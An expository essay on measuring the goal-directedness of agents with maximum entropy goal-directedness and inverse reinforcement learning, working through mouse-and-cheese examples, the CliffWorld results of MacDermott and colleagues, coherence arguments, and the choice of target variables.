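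Normalisation cannot show which of two agents cares more. If one mouse has β = 0.69 and another has β = 2, with cheese at +1 and −1 for both, the second may be more careful or it may be hungrier. Zhu and colleagues fitted their model to 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks and found four reward classes and three temperatures. Birds at higher temperatures flew in more variable directions. In the model, these birds pursue the same preferences less consistently, but they could equally be just as consistent and have weaker preferences. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model with one shared temperature and the same number of groups cannot reproduce the behaviour, but the proof requires all rewards to have the same length. If the lengths could vary, the single-temperature model would fit just as well.

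Ratios between one agent's weights do not have this problem. The mouse's weight on cheese is 2.3 times its weight on being on the left under every convention. Economists likewise divide a shopper's weight on each product feature by the weight on price, which cancels the unknown scale and gives the feature's value in money.

Another approach is to set β before inferring the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to every candidate reward function, require the designer to choose β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead calibrate β by asking a person to pursue a reward function that the observer already knows and finding the value that best fits the person's behaviour. They then use that value to infer an unknown reward.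 This amounts to known-utility inference followed by unknown-utility inference.

In simulations, the calibrated β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. The seven people in a separate test found it hard to demonstrate a route with slippery controls but easy to say which of two routes was better. Calibration improved the rewards inferred from their demonstrations but made little difference to those inferred from their comparisons.

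Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an observer of the 80% mouse considers only two candidates, a mouse with a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for the other outcome, and a mouse that is indifferent. With β set at 0.3, less than half the correct value, the cheese hypothesis has an average log-probability of −0.56, which is higher than the −0.69 for indifference. With β set at 2, its average falls to −0.82, below indifference, because it gives each wrong turn a probability of only 2%. Smaller utilities could have compensated for the high β if the candidates had included them, so a wrong β does harm when the candidates can't be rescaled freely.

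Calibration also assumes that people care about the assigned reward as much as they care about their own goals. People may act more carefully when the outcome matters to them than they do in an exercise.

### Seeking one thing or avoiding its opposite

The rescaling proof also holds when a is negative. With a = −1, an agent that pursues U at rationality β behaves exactly like an agent that pursues −U at rationality −β. The 80% mouse either likes cheese and has β = 0.69, or likes missing cheese but usually fails to get what it likes because β = −0.69.

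Both descriptions give the same forecast, so the goal-directedness score is unaffected. But an observer who looks only at the inferred utility function may get the goal backwards. This matters if the observer then uses that function to train a robot, because ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise it. A robot trained on the utility function from the second description would learn to avoid cheese.

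The simplest remedy is to require β to be positive, as Zhu and colleagues and Virk and colleagues do. This does not change the score if the class of utility functions contains the negative of each of its members. For example, MacDermott and colleagues consider all utility functions that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. They treat functions that differ only by a shift or a positive rescaling as the same, which leaves three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent. A search that allows negative β needs only the cases where the mouse prefers cheese or is indifferent.

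If the class lacks the negatives of some of its utility functions, the observer can add them, or let β be negative and report its sign along with the utility function.

### The score and the best-fitting goal

The search returns the maximum score and a utility function that achieves it. The score measures how well the best-fitting goal in the class predicts the behaviour, and the function is a guess at the agent's goal. Several functions can achieve the same maximum, so we can be certain of the maximum score without being certain of the goal.

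Suppose a lamp always hangs above the cheese. "Get to the cheese" and "get to the lamp" then predict the same moves, and the 80% mouse scores 0.19 against either. The observer can be confident that a class containing both has a score of at least 0.19, but however many trials they run, they can't tell which one the mouse is after unless they separate the lamp from the cheese. Changing the environment can't distinguish U at rationality β from 2U at rationality β/2, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that soft-optimal behaviour in a fixed environment is also unaffected by potential shaping, which adds amounts to the reward that cancel along the agent's path, and by changes to the reward in situations that never arise.

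Ghosal and colleagues found a related difficulty when they simulated people with systematic biases. For some strong biases, the soft-optimal policies for nearly all the candidate rewards were about equally far from the person's behaviour. They were all close to it under extreme short-sightedness and all far from it under extreme optimism. In either case, the observer would learn how good the best fit was but would have almost no basis for choosing a reward.

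The goal can be clear even when the score is low. A mouse that goes to the cheese 55% of the time has a MEG of only 0.005 nats, but after 10,000 trials there would be almost no doubt that it favours the cheese, since a 55% success rate would then be ten standard errors from chance.

### How searching inflates the score

Chance results in a short record inflate the score even for a single named goal, and searching over goals inflates it further. MacDermott and colleagues describe an estimate averaged over recorded trajectories as unbiased, which is correct for a forecast chosen in advance. But the search picks the forecast that scores best on the record, and its score is at least as high as the one the truly best forecast gets on the same record. The maximum is therefore too high on average.

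The effect grows with the size of the class. In ten-trial records of the coin-tossing mouse, fitting β for cheese alone gives an average score of 0.05. Fitting weights on both cheese and left gives an average of 0.12 if the cheese is on each side five times. As a rule, each extra parameter fitted to pure noise adds about half a nat to the total log-probability of the record, so the inflation per trial shrinks as the record gets longer.

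When the class of possible goals is large, an agent that acts at random can get a high score by chance. Suppose the experimenter also puts out 100 irrelevant objects, each placed at random on the left or right in every trial, and the class includes, for each object, the goal of going to it. There is an 89% chance that, in ten trials, the coin-tossing mouse will go to at least one of these objects either nine or more times or at most once. The goal of going to that object then gives the mouse a score of at least 0.37, almost twice the true score of the mouse that finds cheese 80% of the time. If the class allows a separate preference for every trial, the coin-tossing mouse gets 0.69, the highest possible score.

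The score is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the algorithm has the agent's true policy. On a short record, getting stuck on a lower peak makes the score too low and fitting chance patterns makes it too high. The observer can't tell from the score alone which error is larger.

The usual remedy is to fit θ and β on some trajectories and compute the score on others, without refitting. Suppose the coin-tossing mouse goes to one object in nine of ten trials by chance, so the fitted forecast is 90%. On new trials the mouse goes to that object half the time, and the forecast averages 0.51 nats worse than uniform guessing. Unlike MEG, a held-out score can be negative, which means that the apparent goal did not help predict new behaviour. Held-out scores slightly underestimate how well the whole class can predict, because the forecast fitted to limited data is usually not quite the best in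 the class.

In their simulations, Zhu and colleagues measure predictive accuracy on held-out trajectories. They choose the number of rewards and temperatures with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises the log-likelihood by half the logarithm of the number of trajectories for each extra parameter. With 300 trajectories the penalty is 2.9 nats, well above the half nat by which a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood on average. When each of the 300 trajectories had 1,000 steps, this rule found the correct number of both rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting. For neural networks, held-out trajectories are the safer check, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's flexibility. However, an observer who uses held-out trajectories to choose between several classes is fitting to those trajectories, and needs another set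 for the final score.

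## A gridworld experiment in which the two scores come apart

MacDermott and colleagues computed both scores for agents in CliffWorld, a simple environment from a public library of test tasks. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 10 columns and has to reach the top right corner. The top-row squares between the two corners are a cliff. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would, so it is safer to cross by the lower rows and come back up at the far end. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

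This reward served as U for the known-utility score. For the unknown-utility score, the candidates were the utility functions over states that a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units can represent. The network starts from random weights, so results can differ between runs, and MacDermott and colleagues report the mean of several runs.

The scores are much larger than the mouse's because an episode has many more steps. With four moves to choose from, an agent can score at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step. The highest reported score, 37.8, would take at least 28 steps.

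### Optimal agents with larger goals

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four, along the top row and the last column. They computed an optimal policy for each version and scored that policy.

| Squares in the goal | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
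| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four policies are optimal, so a lack of skill can't explain the drop in the known-utility score. An optimal policy scores lower when the reward leaves the agent more freedom. The score is 21 nats lower with three goal squares than with one, a difference equal to the entropy of about 30 fair coin tosses. Some of this freedom probably comes after the agent arrives, since an agent inside a large goal region can move between goal squares and still collect +10 at every step.

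MacDermott and colleagues mapped how often the optimal policy visits each square and found that, even with four goal squares, the agent consistently heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the true reward does, because the true reward is also compatible with going to the other goal squares.

The same thing can happen with a mouse and four holes. Suppose there is cheese behind holes 3 and 4, and the mouse always goes to hole 3 because it is closer. If the utility function counts only cheese, the two holes are equally good, and the mouse scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69. If the utility function instead rewards only going to hole 3, the mouse scores the maximum, ln 4, or 1.39. If there were cheese behind hole 3 alone, the mouse would score 1.39 with either utility function.

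The best-fitting utility function in CliffWorld is therefore not the reward from which MacDermott and colleagues computed the policy. The search worked as intended, since it is meant to find the most predictive candidate. But an observer who treated this function as a full account of what the agent was built to value would wrongly conclude that the more distant goal squares are worth nothing to it.

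### Where the table does not fit the description

MacDermott and colleagues write that the known-utility score decreased as the task became easier. It fell overall, but rose from 16.8 to 18.9 between three and four squares. The calculation uses no random starting weights, so an unlucky run can't explain the rise.

One possible reason is that a larger goal can leave an optimal agent with less freedom. In the two-turn maze, three of the four paths lead to cheese, and a mouse that always finds it scores 0.29. If we put an extra piece of cheese at the left-hand junction, only the two paths that start by going left are optimal, and a mouse that takes them scores 0.69. The fourth goal square in CliffWorld may have had a similar effect, for instance by giving the agent a quicker way to its first +10. This is a guess from the table. The search for β may also have stopped at slightly different points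 in the two cases.

The result for a single goal square is odder, because the unknown-utility estimate is 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. Even the top of the estimate's range is only 36.9. The unknown-utility score is the maximum over the whole class, so it can't be lower than the known-utility score if the class contains the true reward. The class very probably contains the true reward, or something close to it, because the reward takes only three values on 40 squares and the network has 256 hidden units.

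The most likely explanation is that the search did not reach the maximum. The algorithm guarantees only a lower bound, so an estimate of 34.3 is consistent with a true maximum of 37.8 or more. The network's weights may have converged to a lower local maximum, or β times the utility may not have grown large enough, since it must grow without limit to predict an optimal policy perfectly. The range is also four to five times as wide as in the other rows, which would make sense if some runs got closer to the maximum than others.

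An observer could easily do better. If the class contains the true reward, the known-utility score is a lower bound on the unknown-utility score, so the observer can report the larger of the known-utility score and the estimated unknown-utility score. The best run would also be more informative than the mean.

The main finding holds despite this problem, because with two or more goal squares the unknown-utility estimate is already well above the known-utility score, and a better search could only widen the gap. It is less clear whether the unknown-utility score stays level as the goal grows. The estimates all lie between 32 and 36, but the true maxima could vary more.

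### Agents that make mistakes

The other experiment used ε-greedy policies, which pick a random move with probability ε and the best move otherwise. The random move is sometimes the best one, so with four moves and ε = 0.1 the agent picks a worse move 7.5% of the time.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
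| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as ε increases. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the policy gets closer to uniform random choice, which no utility function over states predicts better than guessing does. The known-utility score is already very low at ε = 0.1, where an agent that makes the best move more than nine times out of ten scores 2.4, compared with 37.8 for an optimal agent with a one-square goal.

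Part of the reason is that the first mistakes always lower the known-utility score the most. A small change in expected utility changes the score by β times as much, and β is largest near optimal performance. The one-step mouse's score falls by 0.056 nats when it goes from never missing the cheese to missing it 1% of the time, but by only 0.014 nats when it goes from missing it 20% of the time to 21%.

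The cliff makes this worse, because a soft-optimal policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of utility much less often than mistakes that lose a little, while an ε-greedy agent makes both equally often. Suppose a mouse follows a path with ten forks and reaches the next fork whichever way it turns. A wrong turn reduces its utility by 1 at nine of the forks and by 100 at the tenth, which is beside a ledge. A mouse that never takes a wrong turn scores 10 ln 2, or 6.93.

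Now suppose the mouse takes a wrong turn 5% of the time at every fork. Its expected loss is 5.45, of which 5 comes from the ledge. A soft-optimal mouse that went wrong 5% of the time at the ordinary forks would almost never go wrong at the ledge, so it would lose only 0.45. To match a loss of 5.45, the observer has to lower β until the forecast probability of a wrong turn is 1% at the ledge and 49% at every other fork. This forecast is almost useless at nine of the ten forks, so the mouse scores only 0.64. If the observer instead uses a utility function in which every wrong turn loses the same amount of utility, the forecast can be 5% at every fork, and the mouse scores 4.95.

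Something similar probably happens in CliffWorld. A random move does little harm in the bottom row but a lot next to the cliff, where it can take the agent over the edge. The true reward fixes how bad each mistake is, but the network can represent utility functions in which the cliff is less bad, and these may predict the agent's mistakes better. At ε = 0.1 the unknown-utility score is 76% of what it was for the optimal agent with one goal square. This is about as high as it could be, because an observer who knew the policy exactly would get 75% of the maximum score wherever there is a single best move. At ε = 0.5 such an observer would get 23%, but the search reached only 8%, so either no utility function over states fits those agents well or the search failed to find one that does.

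These comparisons assume that both experiments used the same number of steps and that the ε-greedy agents had a one-square goal, neither of which MacDermott and colleagues state. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly large for an agent that chooses so well. The agents' expected utilities would show whether mistakes near the cliff account for all of it, but the paper doesn't report them.

At the bottom of the table, the known-utility score rises from 0.001 to 0.008, a difference too small to matter much. The score is unsigned, so the rise could mean that the agent with ε = 0.9 does a little worse than chance. An agent that moves entirely at random may stay near its starting corner, while one that follows the optimal policy a tenth of the time would drift along under the cliff, where the wind can blow it upward, and would rarely reach the goal.

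### Reading a high score next to a low one

An agent with a high unknown-utility score and a low known-utility score may have a different goal from the named one, as with the mouse that always goes left. The agent with four goal squares also has this kind of gap, even though its behaviour is optimal for the named goal, because the task is easy and its behaviour fits a narrower version of that goal. The ε-greedy agents have a gap too, because they pursue the named goal but make mistakes of a kind that the soft-optimal model does not predict.

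An observer can often distinguish these cases using information that the calculation already requires. The agent with four goal squares achieves the highest attainable expected utility, whereas the left-going mouse does no better than chance. If the fitted utility function has its highest values inside the named goal region, the agent may be pursuing part of the named goal, and if they lie elsewhere, a different goal is more likely. For an agent that makes mistakes, the observer can check whether mistakes that lose a lot of utility are as common as those that lose little.

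CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop. They call the experiments preliminary, and no larger replication seems to have appeared since. The block-stacking experiments in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* use the capability-based measure instead of MEG.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most similar study in a larger grid, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate text versions of grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. The model made an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. They compared its moves with an optimal policy and did not compute MEG, so their results can't confirm the CliffWorld numbers.

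One of their tests is relevant to the gap between the two scores. The grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. In another grid with a useless key, 75% of the model's suboptimal moves were towards the key. A utility function that assigns value only to reaching the goal treats the two routes as equal, so it cannot predict which one the model will take. A search over utility functions could find the preference only if some of the candidates assigned value to the key.

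## How the choice of candidate utility functions decides the result

An observer could explain why GPT-OSS-20B went out of its way for a useless key by letting the candidate utility functions assign value to keys. If the model also favoured left turns, the functions could assign value to those too. With enough additions, the set of candidate functions can explain any behaviour, so a high score no longer shows that the agent has a goal.

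### A utility function for every behaviour

This problem came up in a debate about whether very capable AI systems must pursue goals. So-called coherence arguments in decision theory conclude that an agent should act as if it were maximising expected utility, because otherwise some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Some people infer that a superintelligent system would maximise expected utility and would therefore be dangerous. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts that we could model such a system as a maximiser but denies that this makes it goal-directed. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, reduces his argument to two premises and a conclusion:

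1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function does not imply that it is goal-directed.

Shah proves the first premise by construction. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after h, and 0 if not. The agent's own policy then earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less. For the second premise, his example is a robot that just twitches. It maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches, but it isn't trying to twitch as often as possible and would do nothing to stop someone from switching it off.

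If utility can depend on whole histories, some utility function fits any sequence of actions, even one that looks inconsistent, such as paying to swap A for B and then paying again to swap B for A. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home are not being foolish, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

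Grace accepts the construction but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. She objects that the argument concerns logical implication, when what matters is probability. Coherence may make some behaviours much more likely than others without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent can look coherent without being so. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for less than the original $5 bought. Some utility function fits this sequence, but if the program in fact prefers more money and more gym access, both it and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

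Shah shows that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent has a goal, because some utility function always fits. Grace's argument is about which agents are likely to exist. It establishes that agents with conflicting preferences, and the means to notice the conflict, will tend to become more consistent. She doesn't know how strong this tendency is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Her argument also depends on what is happening inside the agent. She compares two parked cars, one holding a contented couple and the other a couple who can't agree where to go. An observer who sees only that neither car is moving can't tell which is which. Shah's conclusion therefore stands for inference from behaviour alone, but Grace's argument gives the observer a reason to treat some candidate goals as more plausible than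 others.

The LessWrong reply accepts Shah's argument too, and proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot as well as a program that models the whole world and searches for the highest-utility action, and is much shorter. Shah answered in the comments that this test may measure the observer's ignorance. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it wants something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

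### The highest score any class can give

Shah's construction works for a policy that always takes the same action after the same history. For policies with some randomness, we can use a result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In its simplest case, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it:

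r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

To check that this works, set β to 1 and run the soft-value calculation backwards. At the last step the soft Q-value of each action is just its reward, so the soft value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(ln π(a | s)) = ln Σ π(a | s) = ln 1 = 0

Every state at the last step has a soft value of 0, so the soft Q-values at the step before are again just the rewards, and the same holds at every earlier step. The soft-optimal policy therefore picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(ln π(a | s)), which is π(a | s), the agent's own policy.

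For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the rewards are −0.22 for moving towards the cheese and −1.61 for moving away. The difference is 1.39, which equals the difference between +1 and −1 multiplied by the mouse's β of 0.69, so the construction only recovers the goal of getting cheese. But it works just as well for a mouse with no interest in cheese. If a policy never takes some action, the logarithm of that action's probability is minus infinity, but the observer can approximate the policy as closely as they like by making the action's reward negative enough.

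Every state has the same soft value, so an agent with this utility function has no reason to prefer one state over another. It values acting as it does, regardless of what follows. Cao and colleagues note that assuming a constant value function amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic.

With this utility function, the forecast is the policy itself. Its average log-probability is −H(π), minus the policy's entropy, and uniform guessing averages −n ln k, so the score is n ln k − H(π). No utility function can give a higher one. The known-utility score equals n ln k − H(π_β), where π_β is the most random policy that reaches the agent's expected utility. The agent's own policy reaches that expected utility too, so it can't be more random than π_β. For any utility function U in a class Θ, we therefore have

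0 ≤ MEG_U(π) ≤ MEG_Θ(π) ≤ n ln k − H(π)

If the number of available actions changes from step to step, n ln k becomes the sum of the logarithms of those numbers.

For an example in which all four quantities differ, suppose a light is on in half of the trials. When the cheese is on the left, the mouse finds it 90% of the time. When the cheese is on the right, the mouse always finds it if the light is on, but only 40% of the time if the light is off. Overall it succeeds 80% of the time, so it scores 0.19 against cheese. The best weighted sum of cheese and being on the left scores 0.23, and the ceiling is 0.36. The difference between 0.23 and 0.36 is the part of the mouse's regularity that depends on the light, which no utility function in the class can capture.

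The ceiling depends only on how predictable the agent is. A mouse that follows a fixed list of lefts and rights for ten trials, ignoring the cheese, has a ceiling of 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nats, and so does a mouse that finds the cheese in all ten. If the class of candidate utility functions is rich enough to reach the ceiling, the two mice get the same score.

Even a simple class of utility functions can be that rich. In the original one-step task, without the light, a policy is two numbers, the probabilities of going left when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right. A weighted sum of cheese and being on the left has two weights, which is enough to fit both numbers, exactly or as closely as the observer likes. Every mouse therefore reaches its ceiling against that class. Cao and colleagues show that a policy with S states and k actions has S × (k − 1) independent numbers. An observer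 whose class has about that many free parameters should expect a score near the ceiling, whatever the agent is doing.

Scoring the fitted utility function on new trajectories does not rule out r = ln π. Held-out data expose patterns that arose by chance, but this function describes a real pattern in the agent's behaviour. If the mouse always goes left, a utility function that rewards going left will predict the next hundred trials perfectly. Shah's function of whole histories does fail on new data, because no history occurs twice and the observer has to see each action before assigning its utility, but a function of the current state and action avoids this problem.

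### Leaving the agent's actions out of the target

MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid this result. One option is to penalise complicated utility functions, but that requires a measure of complexity. They instead restrict what the utility functions may depend on. The observer names a set of decision variables D and a set of target variables T. The hypothesis class is then every function that assigns a number to each possible value of T, and the score is the unknown-utility MEG for that class. If T leaves out the agent's actions, the utility function can't reward an action for its own sake.

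For the mouse, one possible target is whether it gets the cheese. Let a be the utility of getting it and b the utility of missing it. The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so its expected utility is (a + b)/2. A mouse that chooses by coin toss also has an expected utility of (a + b)/2, so the left-going mouse scores 0 for every utility function over this target. If the target is instead the side where the mouse ends up, the candidate utility functions include one that favours being on the left, and the left-going mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 for it.

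| Target variables | Always goes to the cheese | Always goes left | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Which side it ends up on | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The middle row shows the drawback of this remedy. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 if the observer records only where the mouse ends up, because it ends up on each side equally often. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be misleadingly low if the agent cares about a variable that nobody thought to measure.

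Adding variables guards against this, but it also brings the class of utility functions closer to one that fits any behaviour. Which side the mouse is on and whether it got the cheese together determine where the cheese was and which way the mouse moved. A utility function over both variables is therefore a utility function over states and actions, and each mouse in the bottom row reaches its maximum. Removing "the mouse's move" from the list of targets has no effect if the move can be inferred from the remaining variables.

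This difficulty is hard to avoid with agents that take instructions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such an agent's goal-directedness shows up fully only if the target variables include the instruction. Suppose a trained mouse goes left when it hears a bell and right when it hears a whistle. It scores 0 if the target is the side alone and 0.69 if the target is both the side and the sound. But a mouse that did the reverse, or always went left, would also score 0.69 on the second target. An observer who wants to know whether the mouse obeys should use a narrower target, such as whether it went to the side the sound indicated.

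In CliffWorld the targets were the squares the agent visits. With 40 squares and four moves, a policy that depends only on the current square has 120 independent numbers, three per square, while a utility function over squares has 40. This class of utility functions therefore could not fit every policy, which is why its scores for the agents that made mistakes are somewhat informative.

### A language model and its own text

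A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. If the target is the text the model writes, the utility function depends only on the model's actions.

Setting r = ln π gives each token a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so the best-fitting goal is to write the kind of text that the model is likely to write. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model's choices have an average entropy of 1 nat. Each token then contributes ln 50,000 − 1, or 9.8 nats, and a 100-token answer scores about 980. If the model is set to always pick its most probable token, the score rises to 1,082, the same as for a program that prints one token 100 times. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against its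 own text would not be very insightful.

Choosing an outcome that the text affects, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests, is more informative. Even then, high scores are easy to get because the model is compared with uniform guessing. A model that always achieves an outcome scores −ln p, where p is the fraction of all possible token strings that would achieve it. Nearly all token strings are gibberish, so any outcome that requires readable text has a tiny p and yields a large score. Comparing two models on the same outcome is more informative than either score alone.

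### Goals on the way to other goals

The observer must also decide how far ahead to look. A mouse may go to the cheese because it wants to be full an hour later. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such a goal will show up even in a variable measured within the next minute, provided that variable captures everything that matters about the agent's choices. They call the goal found in the nearer variable pseudo-terminal, because it looks like something the agent wants for its own sake.

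Let T be the later target and M a set of variables between the decisions and T. Suppose M blocks every path between the decisions and T in the causal diagram, so that once we know M, learning the agent's decisions gives us no further information about T. By the theorem, the agent's score with respect to M is then at least as high as its score with respect to T.

The proof converts each utility function over T into one over M. Take any utility function U_T, and give each value m of the nearer variables the average utility that follows from it:

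U_M(m) = Σ P(t | m) × U_T(t), summed over the values t of T

Because M screens off T, the probabilities P(t | m) are the same whatever policy the agent uses. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_M as under U_T, so the two functions have the same maximum entropy policy set. Every forecast that some utility function over T can supply is thus also available from some utility function over M, and having more forecasts to choose from can't lower the maximum. (At one point the published proof prints this inclusion the wrong way round, but the argument supports the theorem as stated.)

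Suppose the mouse is full an hour later with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.3 if it doesn't, and that being full has utility +1 and not being full has utility −1. Getting the cheese then has expected utility 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and missing it has expected utility 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. These numbers are a rescaled and shifted version of +1 and −1, so the 80% mouse scores 0.19 with respect to both fullness and cheese. A variable nearer to the decision gets a higher score if it records a preference that makes no difference later. For instance, the mouse that always chose the closer of two holes with cheese scores 0.69 with respect to being full and 1.39 with respect to which hole it enters.

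The condition about screening off is essential. The side where the mouse ends up also lies between its decision and the cheese, but a cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69 with respect to cheese and 0 with respect to side. Side does not screen off cheese, because a second path in the diagram runs from the decision back to the position of the cheese, which the mouse responded to, and from there to whether the mouse gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent may want an intermediate variable to take different values in different circumstances, so it may not appear directed towards that variable. If the intermediate variable does screen off the target, the agent has no reason to vary the value it aims for.

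MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer does not have to look arbitrarily far into the future, since an agent directed at outcomes next week must also be directed at outcomes tomorrow. This holds if tomorrow's outcomes include everything through which today's decisions affect next week, which could be a great many things for a complicated agent.

Comparing scores will not reveal which goal is the final one, though, because the ordering always favours variables nearer to the agent's actions, and ultimately the actions themselves. The mouse's observations and moves together screen off everything that happens afterwards. A utility function over observations and moves can reproduce any policy, so no other target can score higher. An observer who always chose the highest-scoring target would therefore conclude that every agent's goal is to act as it does.

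### How finely to divide a goal

Even with the actions left out, a goal can be described in many ways. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, and whether cheese is only a way to stave off hunger. More generally, they ask how to distinguish an agent directed at a state that meets a list of conditions from one directed at a state that meets the same conditions plus one more. They consider this far from trivial without precise definitions of the goals, and think such definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

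MEG provides part of the answer to this question. Suppose that in each trial the experimenter shuffles four holes, one with cheddar, one with mozzarella and two empty. A mouse that always finds cheese, and takes each kind half the time, scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69, if the target is whether it gets cheese. Adding the kind of cheese to the target leaves the score at 0.69. If the mouse instead takes the cheddar 90% of the time and the mozzarella otherwise, the score for getting cheese stays at 0.69, but the score that includes the kind rises to 1.06. This is good evidence that the mouse distinguishes between the two cheeses.

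This works only for distinctions that vary in the experiment. If all the cheddar comes from one farm, "get cheddar" and "get cheddar from that farm" give identical forecasts and scores. The observer could bring in cheddar from elsewhere, but would then face the same question about its age, its shape and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this list has no natural end. A finer target also never scores lower than a coarser one, because its class still includes every utility function that ignores the extra detail. The score can show that a distinction affects the agent's behaviour, but the observer has to decide which distinctions to test.

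Looking inside the agent may not settle what its goal is either. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network could reveal which variables it is directed at. Rajcic and Søgaard respond with the example of a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese specifically, so whether it is searching for cheese depends partly on which things around it are yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against internal methods in general, because other methods use a network's activity while it runs instead of its raw weights. Arghal and colleagues used such a method on GPT-OSS-20B and recovered approximate positions for both the agent and its goal.

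### Frames and what the score is evidence of

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the objection further by arguing that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame. The frame has four commitments: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They regard each choice as arbitrary. As examples for goals, they suggest that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° might have the goal of doing so, and that a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

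MEG does depend on a frame in this sense. If the broken thermostat has 20 possible settings and the target is the setting, it scores ln 20, or 3.0 nats, at every step. If the target is the occupants' comfort, and the weather varies so much that a constant setting suits them no more often than a random one would, the thermostat scores 0.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change a score just as much. Abel and colleagues mention a learning program whose boundary may or may not include its random number generator. Suppose the coin-tossing mouse goes left on heads and right on tails. If the coin is part of the mouse, its moves are random and its ceiling is 0. If the coin is part of the environment, the mouse's moves follow from what it sees, and it scores 0.69 with respect to whether its side matches the coin. The same issue arises with language models. Arghal and colleagues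 found that once GPT-OSS-20B had written out its reasoning, the probability of the move it then chose was close to 1. An observer who counts the reasoning as part of the state will therefore find the model almost perfectly predictable. Arghal and colleagues instead counted how often the model made each move over repeated runs, which treats the reasoning as part of the agent and allows its moves to be uncertain.

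MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters a great deal. They suggest thinking of MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. The score is then relative to the variables but not subjective, because any two observers who agree on the environment, the decisions and the targets must calculate the same number for a given policy. The left-going mouse's scores of 0 for cheese and 0.69 for side don't contradict each other, because they are measured for different targets. Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, but we have no such rules for converting MEG scores between sets of variables. We know only that finer targets, and nearer ones that screen off the later ones, never score lower.

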